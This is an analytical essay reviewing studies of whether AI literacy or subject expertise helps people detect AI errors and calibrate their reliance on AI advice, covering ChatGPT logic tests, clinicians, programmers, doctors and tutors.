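| Average, out of 20 | Study 1, with ChatGPT | Study 2, with ChatGPT | Study 2, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
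| Participants | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| Actual score | 13.0 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Estimated score | 16.5 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

In the first study, people got seven questions wrong on average but thought they had missed only three or four. Even if every answer they doubted was a mistake, they failed to notice about half of their mistakes. ChatGPT is probably not the main cause of this overestimation, because in the second study people without it overestimated their scores by just as much.

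People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. Both correlations are small but unlikely to be due to chance. From the reported figures, someone one standard deviation above average in technical understanding would overestimate by roughly 1.5 points more than someone one standard deviation below. The correlations were 0.10 and 0.14 for critical appraisal, and 0.05 and 0.09 for practical application. Of these four, only the 0.14 was statistically significant.

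Hudson, in *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, overstates a weak tendency by writing that AI-literate users were "the most overconfident". The headline is also misleading, because the Dunning-Kruger effect did not reverse. The effect is the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate themselves more than people who do well. Fernandes and colleagues conclude from a statistical model that it disappeared with ChatGPT. In their first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated themselves by about 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7.

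Actual scores are more relevant to error detection. ChatGPT alone got almost a third of the questions wrong, so people who were better at catching its errors should have scored higher, provided they could work out the right answer. But none of the three parts of AI literacy correlated significantly with scores in either study.

The confidence ratings that participants gave after each question were a weak guide to which answers were right. For people with ChatGPT, the ratings scored an average of 0.62 on this measure in both studies, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the second study, those who reported more technical understanding scored slightly worse (a correlation of −0.21). The correlation in the first study was −0.10 and could have been due to chance.

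### Self-rated knowledge

The link between AI literacy and overestimation may have little to do with AI. People who rate themselves generously on an AI literacy questionnaire may also overestimate their logic scores. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people with limited knowledge may overrate their AI literacy.

Another possible explanation is that participants completed SNAIL after the logic test, so those who believed they had done well with ChatGPT may have rated their understanding of AI more highly.

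The researchers did not give SNAIL to the group without AI, although doing so could have helped test the first explanation. If people in that group who claimed technical understanding had also overestimated their scores, generous self-rating would be the likelier cause. A test of what people actually know about AI would have been even more informative.

A course could still make people overconfident, as BCG's researchers suspected the overview given to consultants did. But a weak correlation between two self-assessments is little evidence for that suspicion.

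### Clinicians unfamiliar with machine learning

A multi-country experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2023) seems more favourable to AI knowledge. According to Puppart and Aru, participants with more background knowledge of AI tended to both over-rely and under-rely on it less. Less over-reliance alone would be less encouraging, because general distrust of AI could produce it. But people with a background in AI might also have been better at the task itself, and the researchers could not randomly assign people's backgrounds.

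Puppart and Aru also cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues. Clinicians who described themselves as "not at all familiar" with machine learning were reportedly seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those "extremely familiar" with it.

The sevenfold difference probably refers to odds rather than probabilities. If it referred to probabilities, the most familiar clinicians could have chosen the AI's treatment at most one time in seven, even if the least familiar always chose it. With odds, the gap in how often the two groups chose it could be much smaller. For example, if the most familiar clinicians chose it 30% of the time (odds of 3 to 7), the least familiar would have chosen it 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1), which is only two and a half times as often.

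Some clinicians who chose the AI's treatment may have chosen it without the AI's advice, and others may have been following good advice. The comparison suggests that clinicians who knew machine learning were harder to influence, but not that they caught more errors. Their familiarity was self-reported, and they may have differed from their colleagues in age, training or workplace.

### Programmers given bad advice

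Leffrang and colleagues studied bad advice directly in an experiment with programmers. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI, gives the sample as 542 people in the United States. The study is a registered report in *Business & Information Systems Engineering*, so reviewers assessed the plan before the researchers collected any data, as the journal's *Registered Reports* explains. This makes it harder for researchers to choose a hypothesis to fit their results.

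The protocol for *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?* describes how a coding assistant can give bad advice through no fault of the model. If a programmer asks for code that uses a data file but does not share the file, the assistant guesses the most likely column names, some of which may not exist.

The programmer sees only that the code is wrong, and may decide that the assistant is incompetent. Psychologists call this correspondence bias, the tendency to attribute behaviour to character or ability and overlook the circumstances. The researchers expected AI-literate programmers to be less prone to it, because they would know that missing information can cause hallucinations. They therefore expected these programmers to take less of the bad advice, but to be relatively willing to take good advice on the next task.

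Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025) report in a working paper, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, that AI-literate people took less advice, "especially while receiving bad advice, but not exclusively". This suggests that their mistrust was somewhat selective, which is more than the Estonian students showed after reading about ChatGPT's weaknesses. But they also took less advice when it was not bad, so whether their mistrust is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant errs.

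Knowing more about AI can lead people to rely on it more. The protocol cites a 2023 experiment by Pinski and colleagues in which people who read instructions about AI delegated to it more often, by 14.1 percentage points. This was probably sensible, because the AI improved people's performance on average. People who understand AI might rely on it more when it is good and less when it is bad, but an experiment in which the AI is mostly right is weak evidence about whether they would catch its errors.

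### Trust from one case to the next

If knowledge of AI works mainly by reducing trust, it should lead people to reject more good advice along with the bad. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, found this pattern among doctors who each diagnosed 30 cases with a simulated AI. The doctors first answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and answered again. After each case, they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI.

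Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Trust was not randomly assigned, and a doctor with low trust may just have seen the AI make a mistake.

Srinivasan and Thomason also cite earlier research in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict how much they relied on an AI. Recent experience with a particular AI may therefore matter more than a person's general attitude to the technology. This could partly explain why broad measures of AI literacy predict behaviour so weakly.

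### Knowledge of the subject

To catch a column name that an AI invented, a programmer mainly needs to know what is in the data file. Someone who knows the file may spot the error immediately without ever having heard of hallucinations, and someone who doesn't may miss it even if she can explain how language models work. Researchers who measure only AI literacy can easily attribute to it the effect of knowing the subject.

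In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. All participants began with a short training module on effective praise. They then judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by recognising specific effort instead of just saying "good job".

Each participant judged 20 responses without AI, 20 with GPT-4's verdict shown as a label, and further sets with explanations. In each set with AI help, the AI judged 16 responses correctly and four incorrectly. The under-reliance rates below are calculated from the accuracy and over-reliance figures.

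| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with the AI's label | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Errors without AI on responses the AI got wrong | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Errors with the AI's label on such responses (over-reliance) | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Right labels rejected (under-reliance) | about 21% | about 13% |

With the label alone, tutors over-relied less than online participants did (*p* = .034). This difference is hard to attribute to expertise, because tutors were no more accurate than online participants when working without AI, at least after everyone had completed the module. The tutors were also younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39 for the online group.

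Most of the errors the researchers counted as over-reliance would have happened without the AI. Both groups made errors on about half of the responses the AI labeled wrongly when they worked alone. The wrong labels raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for online participants. This gap could well be due to chance, because each person saw only four wrong labels in each set.

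Tutors also rejected more of the AI's correct labels. They accepted about 79% of correct labels and 66% of wrong ones, a gap of 13 points. Online participants accepted about 87% and 75.5%, a gap of 11. The two groups were about equally good at telling correct labels from wrong ones, but tutors were less inclined to follow the AI. This may reflect confidence in their professional judgement, although the figures can't establish that. Because the AI was right 80% of the time, following it less often left tutors less accurate than online participants when both had the AI's help.

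In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists did much better than inexperienced ones when the AI was wrong, which is better evidence for the value of subject knowledge. Knowledge of AI could still matter if it leads people to check more answers, but as with general warnings, the benefit depends on which errors they can recognise.

If learning about AI leads people to check 60 of every 100 wrong answers instead of 40, a specialist who recognises 80% of the errors she checks will catch 48 instead of 32. A novice who recognises only 20% will catch 12 instead of 8. The specialist gains four times as much from the same change in checking. A study of novices might therefore find almost no relationship between AI literacy and error detection, even if the more literate novices did check more answers.
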